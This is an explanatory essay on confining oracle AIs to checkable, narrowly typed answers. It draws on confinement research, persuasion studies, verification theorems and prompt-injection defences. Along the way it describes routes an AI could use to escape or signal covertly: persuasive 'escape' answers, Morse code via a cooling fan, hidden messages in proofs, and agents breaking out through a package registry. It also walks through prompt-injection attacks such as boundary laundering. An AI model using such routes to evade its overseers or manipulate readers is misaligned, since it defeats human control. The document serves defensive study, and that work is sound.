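# Restricting an oracle AI to checkable answers through constrained output channels

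## What an oracle is and what its answers can do

An oracle AI is an AI system that its builders confine so that it is meant to influence the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery, has no network connection and may not run programs outside its own computer. Its answers have effects only when a person or a program uses them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) set out the idea and its difficulties in *Thinking inside the box*. Sarma and Hay (2017) point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* that "oracle" can also mean, in a weaker sense, a component that a larger system consults on one subject, such as a computer algebra program that works out integrals. Writers on confinement usually mean a general system, possibly one far more intelligent than its users.

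The case for building an oracle is that confinement limits the ways an AI can do damage. An AI with access to factories, bank accounts or networks has more ways to do damage than its designers could list. Without that access, its answers are the only thing left to guard. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013), a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, adds that people could agree more easily on an oracle. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to carry their own values, which would take a long time to describe, but all of them could accept one short description of a safe oracle, that it stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong warns against taking the comparison too literally. Most open questions also have many true answers, so an oracle that answers accurately could still choose among them for their effect on the reader.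 Sarma and Hay also report the hope that an oracle could help researchers design safe autonomous systems before anyone has worked out how to give an AI human values.

Most frontier systems of 2026 run as agents that browse, write and execute code, and call other software to pursue a task. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, counts tool use and planning among the abilities that make such agents economically valuable. An oracle is therefore no longer the default. A developer has to choose to restrict a system to answering questions, which makes it somewhat less useful.

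Some researchers still pursue the idea in a changed form. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" whose only actions are to compute probabilities for answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the proposal. Earlier work, they write, tried to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas they would train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. During training, the later effects of a prediction never count as a reward. Their guarantees hold only under stated assumptions about that training, and leave out people who put an honest predictor to harmful use. A restricted output channel is a separate precaution, and it matters most where nobody can be sure what the system inside the box is trying to achieve. (An output channel is any path by which information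 leaves the confined system, whether or not anyone intended it.)

### What an answer can do to its reader

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents the central worry in a simple model, which assumes that the box is perfect. The oracle receives a question and chooses one output from a set o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. Each of the ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, ends the exchange. Output e eventually leads its readers to release the oracle, which brings the largest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward chooses e.

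The model deliberately assumes that such an output exists, that the oracle can find it and that the oracle would try to escape. These pessimistic assumptions mean it proves nothing about any particular system, but it does show that stronger containment doesn't help when the escape route is a permitted answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke respond with two designs that leave the containment unchanged. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people have vetted, and a counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

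One form e might take is persuasion, which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered first. A very capable oracle could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, tailor its arguments to each of them, and exploit rivalries within the institution that runs it. But it need not argue at all. Armstrong's companion paper describes useful technology with a hidden "poison pill", and an oracle that the economy comes to depend on so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. Sarma and Hay worry about answers that are hard to verify and that advance a plan without the user's knowledge.

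For years the main evidence on persuasion was a role-play. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in text conversations with five volunteer gatekeepers, who would receive $10 if they kept the AI in the box. Three let it out. The test was tiny and informal, the stakes were small, and a human played the AI.

In much larger experiments since then, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, collected 18,978 conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change somebody's mind. The AI systems did better than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. After coaching, the experts could match the AI when the experimenters limited it to human speed and message length. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage came from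 supplying more information faster, an advantage that a narrow output channel can remove.

AI models can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models moved average belief in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the accurate side. Instructing the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced their power to mislead, and later corrections reversed the effect. An oracle's operators could use corrections if they knew the truth from another source, but they could not rely on the instruction, because a system they do not trust may ignore it.

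The experiments closest to an oracle's situation use questions with right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then let them discuss five of these with an AI assistant. The first four conversations established the assistant's track record, and the fifth measured how much participants relied on it. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with a previously reliable assistant 67% of the time and with a previously wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, which the researchers count as equally persuasive. Conversation also persuaded people substantially more than a one-line hint that named an answer.

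However, there is good evidence that chatbots have little effect on people's views in everyday use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla attributes the difference to a chatbot's inability to force its user into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise found strong effects in studies but no evidence of them outside studies.

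These results should lower estimates of how easily an AI can persuade the public. They are less reassuring about an oracle, because its reader has asked for the answer, lacks a better source and intends to act on it. That reader is more like Jones's participants who received no feedback than like someone who half-notices a remark about economic policy.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer security faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote and the customer does not trust. A firm might run its payroll through an outside supplier's tax program, which has to read confidential figures that the firm does not want the supplier to see. Lampson wanted a form of confinement that would prevent any program from leaking such data, even if a misbehaving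 program broke down as a result.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are files and other memory that the service can write and an outsider can read. The obvious case is a file left in the owner's directory, but Lampson also showed how two programs could pass a stream of bits by opening and closing files, since each can test whether the other has a file open. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels are paths that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a service can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, and another program can read the pattern from changes in its own speed. Noise slows such a signal but doesn't stop it, because a suitable code can still get the message through. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, applies these categories to AI with plainer examples.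 A text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a processor's cooling fan becomes a covert one if the AI can control it to send Morse code.

Total isolation would block every leak, but Lampson rejected it as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information. The more usable masking rule requires a confined program to let its caller determine everything it puts into its legitimate and covert channels. On the covert channels, the trusted core of the operating system enforces a pattern the caller specifies, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unneeded disk accesses. Where this is too inefficient, Lampson suggests accepting some leakage and capping its rate.

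The bill for the service is an example of how the rule works on a legitimate channel. The supplier must receive a copy of the bill, so a malicious service could leak payroll data by encoding it in the amount. If the customer restricts the form of bills, Lampson wrote, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits". Masking eliminates the leak by having the customer calculate the bill from the supplier's published prices, while the service may only accept or refuse the job, as a vendor does with a purchase order.

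A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two equally available alternatives. Each additional bit doubles the number of cases that can be distinguished, so an oracle's choice among 32 equally available answers carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits. A bill that may take any of 1,024 amounts carries 10 bits. Thirty bits are enough to single out one item among about a billion, so "tens of bits" is much more information than it sounds.

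An oracle's answer plays the same role as the bill, but masking cannot close this channel, because an operator who could determine the answer in advance would have no reason to ask. The operator can still restrict the answer's form. The operator fixes the answer type, which is the exact set of values an answer may take, and the oracle picks one of them.

The two problems also differ in whom they protect. Lampson wanted to stop data from leaking to an outsider who was waiting for it. An oracle's designer has to prevent leaks too, since the system might signal to another machine, but must also protect the person who reads the answer. A data diode, which is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, can block signals in the other direction but doesn't protect the reader from the answers it lets through.

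Lampson noticed that a service, besides leaking, "may not perform as advertised", but set that problem aside and saw no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program. Bad work at least leaves evidence in its incorrect outputs, while a leak usually leaves none. For an oracle, that evidence helps only if somebody can tell that an output is incorrect, and Jones's participants without feedback mostly had no way to tell.

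### Three aims and three tests

Discussions of restricted oracles often fail to distinguish three aims: limiting what the oracle can output, making the output checkable, and making the output harmless to use. A design can achieve any one of these without achieving the others.

Schroeder de Witt's note shows how a cap on leaked bits can fail to limit harm. If the service and its owner are both capable of strategy and share enough knowledge of the world, they can recognise which fact about the customer would do the most damage, such as a medical diagnosis or a likely default on a loan. The service can then use whatever capacity is left to send that fact, which may take only a single bit. The cap still holds, but it limits the harm only if the sender is not strategic, if the two parties have no shared way to settle on a damaging fact, or if the remaining capacity is too small to carry even that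 fact. This argument concerns two colluding parties, but Armstrong makes a related point about an oracle and its honest reader in the companion paper. Restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow an attempt at manipulation, but the content of those answers could still push human development in a particular direction.

Whether an answer can be checked doesn't depend on its length. A program can check every step of a proof in a formal language, even if the proof is millions of symbols long. But nobody can check today a yes or no on whether a research programme will have paid off in twenty years, though that answer is only one bit. A correct answer can also be harmful. Anyone can confirm the prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but if that number protects encrypted messages, publishing the factors permanently exposes the messages.

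Three tests make these aims precise enough to apply to a particular question and answer:

- Easily verified: a person or a program can establish that the answer is correct, at acceptable cost and without trusting the oracle that produced it.
- Reversible: after somebody has acted on the answer, people can restore the earlier state at an acceptable cost.
- Free of side effects: neither the answer nor its use changes anything in the world that the question did not ask for.

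Suppose a delivery firm asks an oracle which of 32 routes is the shortest. The answer carries 5 bits, and the firm can verify it by measuring all 32 routes. The choice is reversible, since the vans can go back to the old route the next day. But if the shortest route runs past a school, following the answer has a side effect that the firm would not discover by measuring distances.

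## Choosing questions whose answers can be checked

Whether anyone can verify an answer depends mostly on the question, so an operator has to plan the check before asking. Questions fall into three groups according to what could show that an answer is right.

A witness question has an answer that includes a witness, an object that a program can test. The witness may be a proof in a formal language, the factors of a number, or a satisfying assignment, which gives each variable in a logical formula a value of true or false so that the whole formula is true. A forecast question, such as what tomorrow's weather will be, has no witness when the answer arrives, but we can score the answer against later events. A judgement question has neither a witness nor a later event to settle it. Requests for strategic advice are judgement questions, and so is "is this system safe?" as people usually ask it.

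Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To factor 8,633 by trial division, a person divides it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The search can stop at the square root, about 92.9, because the smaller of two factors cannot exceed it. Of the 24 primes up to that point, only the last, 89, divides 8,633 exactly. Checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. (If the question asks for prime factors, the checker must also confirm that 89 and 97 are prime, which takes four short divisions each.) For a number several hundred digits long, the multiplication still takes a fraction of a second, while trial division can take too long to finish on any real computer. The result of the multiplication doesn't depend on who supplied the factors, so the check works even if the oracle is hostile.

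Aaronson's *The NP genie* describes a looser version in which people check the answers. The imaginary genie can answer only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince every competent person who examined it, so nobody needs to trust the genie. It could reveal where the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 lies, or where to dig for intact dinosaur DNA. One reader, Ernest Davis, asked how anyone who dug up the Ark of the Covenant could confirm what it was. Another, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, objected that the plans that would stop climate change are not the same as the plans that sound good to people, and suspected that an adversarial oracle would exploit the difference. Aaronson then asked readers to explain how they would verify the answer to each question they proposed.

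### A contest for oracle questions

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful to ask a low-bandwidth or a counterfactual oracle. Both designs work in episodes, each consisting of one question, its answer and its reward, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain. After seeing some of the entries, Armstrong also required entrants to decide how long the episode would last and how to calculate the outcome by its end. Armstrong named the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020).

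| Proposed question | What would settle the answer | Armstrong's response |
|---|---|---|
| Where is there evidence of the most serious crime now planned or in progress? | Investigators search the place named | Joint winner, low-bandwidth oracle |
| Which line of criticism of this plan is most worth pursuing? | People pursue it and a random alternative, then judge between them | Joint winner, low-bandwidth oracle |
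| What would people produce if they did this difficult work themselves? | Comparison with the work they later produce | Winner, counterfactual oracle |
| What is the password to this abandoned bitcoin wallet? | The wallet opens | Accepted as an entry |
| What is the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox (why nobody has seen aliens)? | Nothing within one episode | Sent back for an outcome rule |
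| What advice would best help us build friendly AI? | Nothing stated | Sent back for an outcome rule |

The wallet password is a witness question in the strict sense. A second advantage, as its author pointed out, is that a program could paste the password straight into the wallet, so no person would ever read the oracle's output. The crime question is more like Aaronson's genie, because the witness is physical evidence that people have to recognise.

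The entry on criticising plans turns a judgement question into a forecast of what the judges will think. Armstrong had suggested the same method for choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The oracle names team A, the operators pick team B at random, and after a year they reward the oracle if they judge that A did better. The resulting score measures agreement with the judges, so an oracle could score well by exploiting their mistakes. The judges may also favour a team because they know the oracle chose it. Another entrant addressed that problem by having the oracle rank a million proposed experiments and a program pick three of them at random. People would run those three, and experts would rank the results before the program revealed the oracle's ranking.

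The entrant who asked about the Fermi paradox argued that a false answer would fit the evidence less and less well over time. That may be true, but an oracle whose episode ends this month gains or loses nothing from what astronomers learn in fifty years. In the meantime, the operators would have no grounds for believing its answer.

One participant in the discussion assumed that a correct formal mathematical proof could not contain a hidden message. Armstrong replied that it would be easy to hide one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. Another participant proposed accepting only the shortest proof, along with a second proof, seen only by the checker, that no shorter one exists.

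### Why "yes" is easier to check than "no"

Logicians can describe precisely what witness questions have in common. Suppose a program takes a problem *a* and a candidate answer *w*, and always finishes with a verdict on whether *w* passes. Let R(*a*, *w*) mean that *w* passes the check for *a*. A Σ₁ statement (pronounced "sigma one") has the form ∃*w* R(*a*, *w*), which means that some candidate passes. A Π₁ statement ("pi one") can have the form ∀*w* ¬R(*a*, *w*), which means that every candidate fails, so no solution or counterexample exists.

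One candidate that passes the check is enough to prove a true Σ₁ statement, but a true Π₁ statement says that every candidate fails, so a list of failures proves it only if the list is complete. Some searches can be completed. For example, 8,641 is prime because none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it, and any factorisation would have to include one of them. Most interesting searches are infinite or too long for any computer to finish.

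*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this distinction to compare two events of that year. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an isolated environment. The agents got out through its package registry, which was used to download software and was the only component with internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Kang and Kim argue that both events involved the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates (exploits in July, proofs in October), a program tests them, and the loop keeps whatever passes.

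Mathematicians want to know that a proof exists, which is a Σ₁ claim, and finding a proof settles it. OpenAI wanted to know that no way out of its test environment existed, which is a Π₁ claim. It had tested the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered. A failed search for exploits is riskier than a failed search for a proof, which wastes only effort, because the defender goes on relying on a system that may still be exploitable.

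Kang and Kim prove that a more capable model cannot close this gap. In their loop, a proposer suggests candidates for each problem in some order, and a budget limits how many the loop may try. The loop replies "yes" when a candidate passes and "no" when the budget runs out. Every "yes" is correct, because the passing candidate is there to inspect. But if no program can decide in every case whether a solution exists, as is true of finding proofs or exploits in general, the loop replies "no" to infinitely many problems that do have a solution.

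If the loop gave only finitely many wrong "no" answers, a programmer could put those problems in a table and make the loop answer "yes" to each. The corrected loop would decide every case, which contradicts the assumption. The argument doesn't depend on how good the proposer is, so it applies equally to a model trained on every proof ever written and to a program that tries candidates in numerical order. Removing the budget doesn't help, because a loop that eventually tries every candidate will find any solution that exists but will run forever when there is none.

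A better proposer finds more solutions within the same budget. The theorem gives no error rate, and a strong model's "no" might be right nearly every time on the questions people actually ask. But the operator can't tell from the reply alone which "no" answers are right.

The problem is worse for an oracle, which may have motives, unlike Kang and Kim's proposer. When a confined and possibly hostile system replies "no solution exists", there may be no solution, the search may have failed, or the oracle may have found a solution and withheld it. Aaronson suggests that the genie's failure to produce evidence is valuable information that no evidence exists. That holds if the genie is honest and all-knowing, but assuming so requires the trust that the evidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

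A proof can make a "no" answer checkable. Suppose a program starts a counter at 0, adds 2 at every step and raises an alarm if the counter reaches 7. Nobody can watch it forever, but the counter starts even and each step keeps it even, so it never reaches 7. Kang and Kim describe this as the usual form of a safety proof. The prover finds a property (an invariant) that holds at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad event. The proof is finite, and a program can check it. So although the statement it proves is Π₁, the question "is there a proof that no solution exists?" is Σ₁, and the proof is a witness for a "yes". The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ statement, and searches after 1859 found no counterexample, but it was settled only by the proof of November 2026.

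An operator can therefore accept three replies: a solution, a proof that there is none, or "nothing found", which the operator should not treat as evidence either way. An honest oracle will sometimes be unable to do better than the third reply, because some true Π₁ statements have no proof in a given system of axioms.

Kang and Kim add that risk remains even with a proof, because the checker might be unsound, the axioms inconsistent, or the definitions different from what people meant. If the proof concerns a real system, the mathematical model also has to match that system. OpenAI's tests treated the registry only as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof of containment based on that model would not have prevented the escape.

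### The limits of a fixed verifier

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that when answers are programs, an operator cannot replace individual proofs with one set of rules that sorts safe answers from unsafe ones. In the paper's setting, a gatekeeper reads each program that an AI assistant submits and decides whether to run it. A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden action, which the paper calls opening the safe. The rulebook can be as long as its writers like, but a machine must be able to check the evidence for every approval in finite time. No such rulebook approves every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

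The proof relies on programs that try to solve a puzzle and open the safe only if they succeed. Such a program is safe exactly when its puzzle has no solution, so a complete rulebook would have to certify every unsolvable puzzle as unsolvable, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. In one example, the program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. Running the program for a while would not settle whether it is safe, because there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸.

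The theorem assumes that the assistant writes in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time; that the rule concerns a program's observable behavior rather than its text; and that every approval needs evidence a machine can check. If the operator limits programs to T steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running each program for T steps. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that is always right must spend close to that long on some programs, so it cannot reliably avoid this work by reading the code.

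These failures are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. The problem is programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Given any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle can construct a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Random testing therefore gives little assurance about an untrusted oracle, because the oracle can choose what it submits.

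Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different and weaker route. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan proves that for any fixed, sound proof system, there is a complexity threshold such that the system can never prove that a particular case both complies with a policy and exceeds the threshold. Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases of high complexity. This does not follow, because the difficulty is in proving that something is complex, a limit that Gregory Chaitin established in the 1970s. Compliance itself may be trivial to prove. If the policy is that a message must end in a zero, a program only has to check the last character, however complex the rest of the message is.

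Hasan's practical recommendation, that each output should come with its own proof, has better support in Pérez-Acle's work. In proof-carrying code, the producer of a program supplies a proof that it obeys the rules. The gatekeeper checks the proof and refuses any program that arrives without a valid one. It doesn't have to find the proof itself or classify every possible program. This only partly avoids the classification problem, because the gatekeeper still rejects infinitely many safe programs, but if the checker is sound it never admits an unsafe one. An oracle's operator can usually accept those rejections, because the operator needs only one safe program that does the job.

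Trusting the oracle directly would not remove these limits. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers a system that may reply "don't know" but never gives a wrong answer, and whose users assume that it never does. The paper constructs a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will finish, and that runs forever if the reply is "yes". An accurate system cannot reply "yes", so the program finishes, and anyone who trusts the system can prove this. The system therefore fails on a problem that its users can solve. The example is contrived, and the paper's definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that one such failure is enough to miss it. Still, it is another reason not to infer much when an oracle gives no answer.

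### Are there enough checkable questions?

Restricting an oracle to witness questions is worthwhile only if there are enough important ones to ask. The best evidence that there are comes from mathematics in 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October catalogue of 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 in the catalogue, it fully solved 63% and settled special cases of another 27%. One paper settles a long-open version of Hilbert's tenth problem by showing that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

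The resolved problems extended well beyond one company's catalogue. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

Counterexamples, the simplest kind of witness, make up only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's catalogue, and most of the rest are general proofs. This matters for oracles because a program can check a proof that covers infinitely many cases, but it could never finish testing those cases one by one.

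For 42% of the results in the catalogue, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statements match the original problems, and nobody had done so when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs. The model also tried and failed to solve about 3,600 other problems, and the failed attempts don't show whether those problems are false, unprovable or merely harder.

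It is less clear whether these results are useful outside mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but had no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas. That is reasonable, since technology has often drawn on older mathematics. But an operator who wants practical help soon would get less from such an oracle than one might expect from the number of solved problems.

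The worry is stronger for everyday professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Human graders scored GPT-6.2 Astra 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, a large difference that did not show up in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two are roughly level. The models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and no witness could show that the right ones were picked.

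Restricting an oracle to checkable answers sacrifices little usefulness in mathematics but a lot in strategy or research planning, where good judgement is most of what the user wants. An operator can recover some of that usefulness by asking for checkable pieces of a judgement. One entry in Armstrong's contest replaced the question of whether a program is secure with a request for the location and type of its most serious bug. Experts can confirm such a bug without trusting the oracle, and each one it finds is real progress. But if the oracle reports none, the claim that the program has no serious bugs is still an unproved Π₁ statement, and somebody has to decide whether the program is safe enough to use.

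## Defining the set of permitted answers

After choosing a checkable question, the operator specifies every answer the oracle may give. Suppose the question asks for the location and type of a program's most serious bug. An oracle that replies in free text can name a line of code and then argue for a particular repair, which might introduce a worse bug. If the permitted answers contain only a location and a bug type, the oracle cannot include that argument.

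The operator should begin with the decision the answer will inform. Suppose an engineer has time to inspect one part of a program with 400 files, none longer than 2,000 lines. A file number, a line number and one of 50 kinds of bug would describe any finding. That makes 400 × 2,000 × 50 = 40 million possible answers, or about 25 bits.

Many of these answers would lead the engineer to do the same thing. An engineer who reads a whole function at a time does not need a line number, and can identify the kind of bug while reading. If no file has more than 64 functions, a file number from 1 to 400 and a function number from 1 to 64 are enough. That leaves 25,600 answers, or just under 15 bits.

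The type also needs a value for "nothing found", because otherwise an honest oracle that found no bug would have to name a function anyway. In *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, a model that cannot complete its task from the material supplied similarly returns an explicit failure value, if the type includes one.

The release gate, a trusted component outside the oracle, parses and checks each answer, then decides whether to release it. It should reject any answer outside the permitted type, such as one that selects the tenth function in a file with only nine. It should not try to repair a malformed answer, for example by extracting a number from a sentence, because the repair code would then have to interpret text from an untrusted system.

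### What each kind of answer lets through

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry. Its system, FIDES, tracks where an agent's data came from and ranks yes/no answers lowest, followed by choices from a fixed list, then free text. An operator can then allow a yes/no answer drawn from an untrusted email to influence an important action, while barring free text from the same email. This limits the sender's influence to at most one bit, which is still enough for fraud if that bit decides whether to make a payment.

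| Answer type | What it can express | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | A choice between two prepared courses | A false answer |
| Fixed list | A choice among options that people have vetted | The worst option on the list |
| Bounded integer | A score, quantity or position | A wrong value, or any code that fits the range |
| Structured record | Several linked facts, such as a file and a function | Misleading combinations, and more capacity with every field |
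| Formal language | A proof, a program or a sequence of chess moves | Messages in names, comments and unnecessary steps; harmful behavior if somebody runs a program |
| Free text | Anything people can write | Persuasion, instructions and hidden messages |

The bounds on an answer type matter more than its name. A choice from a list of 1,000 options can carry almost 10 bits, while an integer from 0 to 10 can carry about 3.5.

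Formal languages are the hardest to place because a grammar can be strict about structure and still leave the writer much freedom. In a proof, the gate can delete comments, replace variable names with x₁, x₂ and so on, and cap the length, but the oracle can still choose among valid proofs. If the operator only needs to know that the theorem is true, the gate can check the proof and release the single word "proved" instead of the proof.

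### Two models and a typed handover

The most developed work on typed answers comes from research on defending AI agents against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the outside text in a single stream, and no known method makes it reliably follow only the user's instructions.

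Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as sending email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the controller stores the quarantined model's summary under a name such as $VAR2, and the privileged model has the controller display $VAR2 without seeing its contents. Willison made one exception, for sorting text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the quarantined model returned one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

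Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) generalized this kind of exception in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. Hidden variables don't help when the privileged model must decide based on what the text says, so the researchers let the quarantined model pass it integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a decimal point), yes/no values, and items from a list the designer fixed in advance. The quarantined model may combine these in records and short arrays, but may never pass free text for the privileged model to read. They tested the method on three agents, comparing each with an undefended version.

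The shopping agent looks for a product that matches a user's request on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The attacker adds to one customer review a claim that the product is illegal and an instruction to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined model reduces each review to two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews.

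The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. A malicious recipient asks for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions. The defended version converts the recipient's emails into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed set. It keeps the meeting's description in a hidden variable, which the privileged agent can copy into the calendar but cannot read.

The bug-fixing agent repairs real software from written bug reports, and the attacker adds a request to create an unrelated file. The quarantined model outputs a bug category, the likely scale of the repair, and a list of suspicious regions of code, each with a file number, a role, and first and last lines. A planner given only this record and a clean copy of the code writes three repair plans. A judge given the original report then picks the best plan, but it can return only that plan's number.

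| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended → defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0.0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0.0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss of performance in the first two cases, but it reduced successful repairs by about a third in the last. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the bug reports, where explanations in ordinary language are important for finding the right repair. They also needed considerable testing to settle on that record's fields. An operator should expect the same difficulty with an oracle when the useful part of an answer is the explanation. A good type is easy to write when the decision has a few known inputs.

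The zeros come from attacks that used one fixed message per agent, so the test alone is weak evidence of how the agents would fare against a cleverer attacker. The design is better evidence, since the privileged model never reads the attacker's words. The shopping result is also partly due to the use of the median. Suppose five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. If an attacker gets the quarantined model to change one of the nines to a zero, the median stays at 8. If the attacker changed three of the scores to zero, the median would fall to 0, and the agent would probably reject the product even though every value had the right type.

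### CaMeL and the boundary between agents

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a related flaw in the dual-model pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has edited them, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never read the notes itself.

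Their system, CaMeL, adds a record of which sources each value depends on. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program and keeps this record. The call that extracts the address can require a reply in the form of an email address, but the attacker's address has that form too. The protection comes from a separate rule that the assistant must ask the user before sending email to any address that isn't trusted. People have to write and maintain such rules, and users who see too many requests for approval may start to accept them all.

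Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested whether CaMeL still works when several agents cooperate. In one experiment with three agents, all running CaMeL, a coordinator obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. Somebody had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator handled the instruction as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the outsider.

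They call this boundary laundering and prove that it is a general problem. If a system has multiple agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another, some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two compartments, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner cannot see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

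Across five models on a benchmark of 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL on each agent separately lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two models by less than one additional point. A strict interface therefore seems to reduce task success less as models improve, but the reduction is still substantial.

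All of these defences address instructions injected by an outsider. None was designed for a scheming oracle, meaning one that chooses its answers to further its own aims. FIDES explicitly assumes the language model is trustworthy. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan, so a scheming model could write a harmful one.

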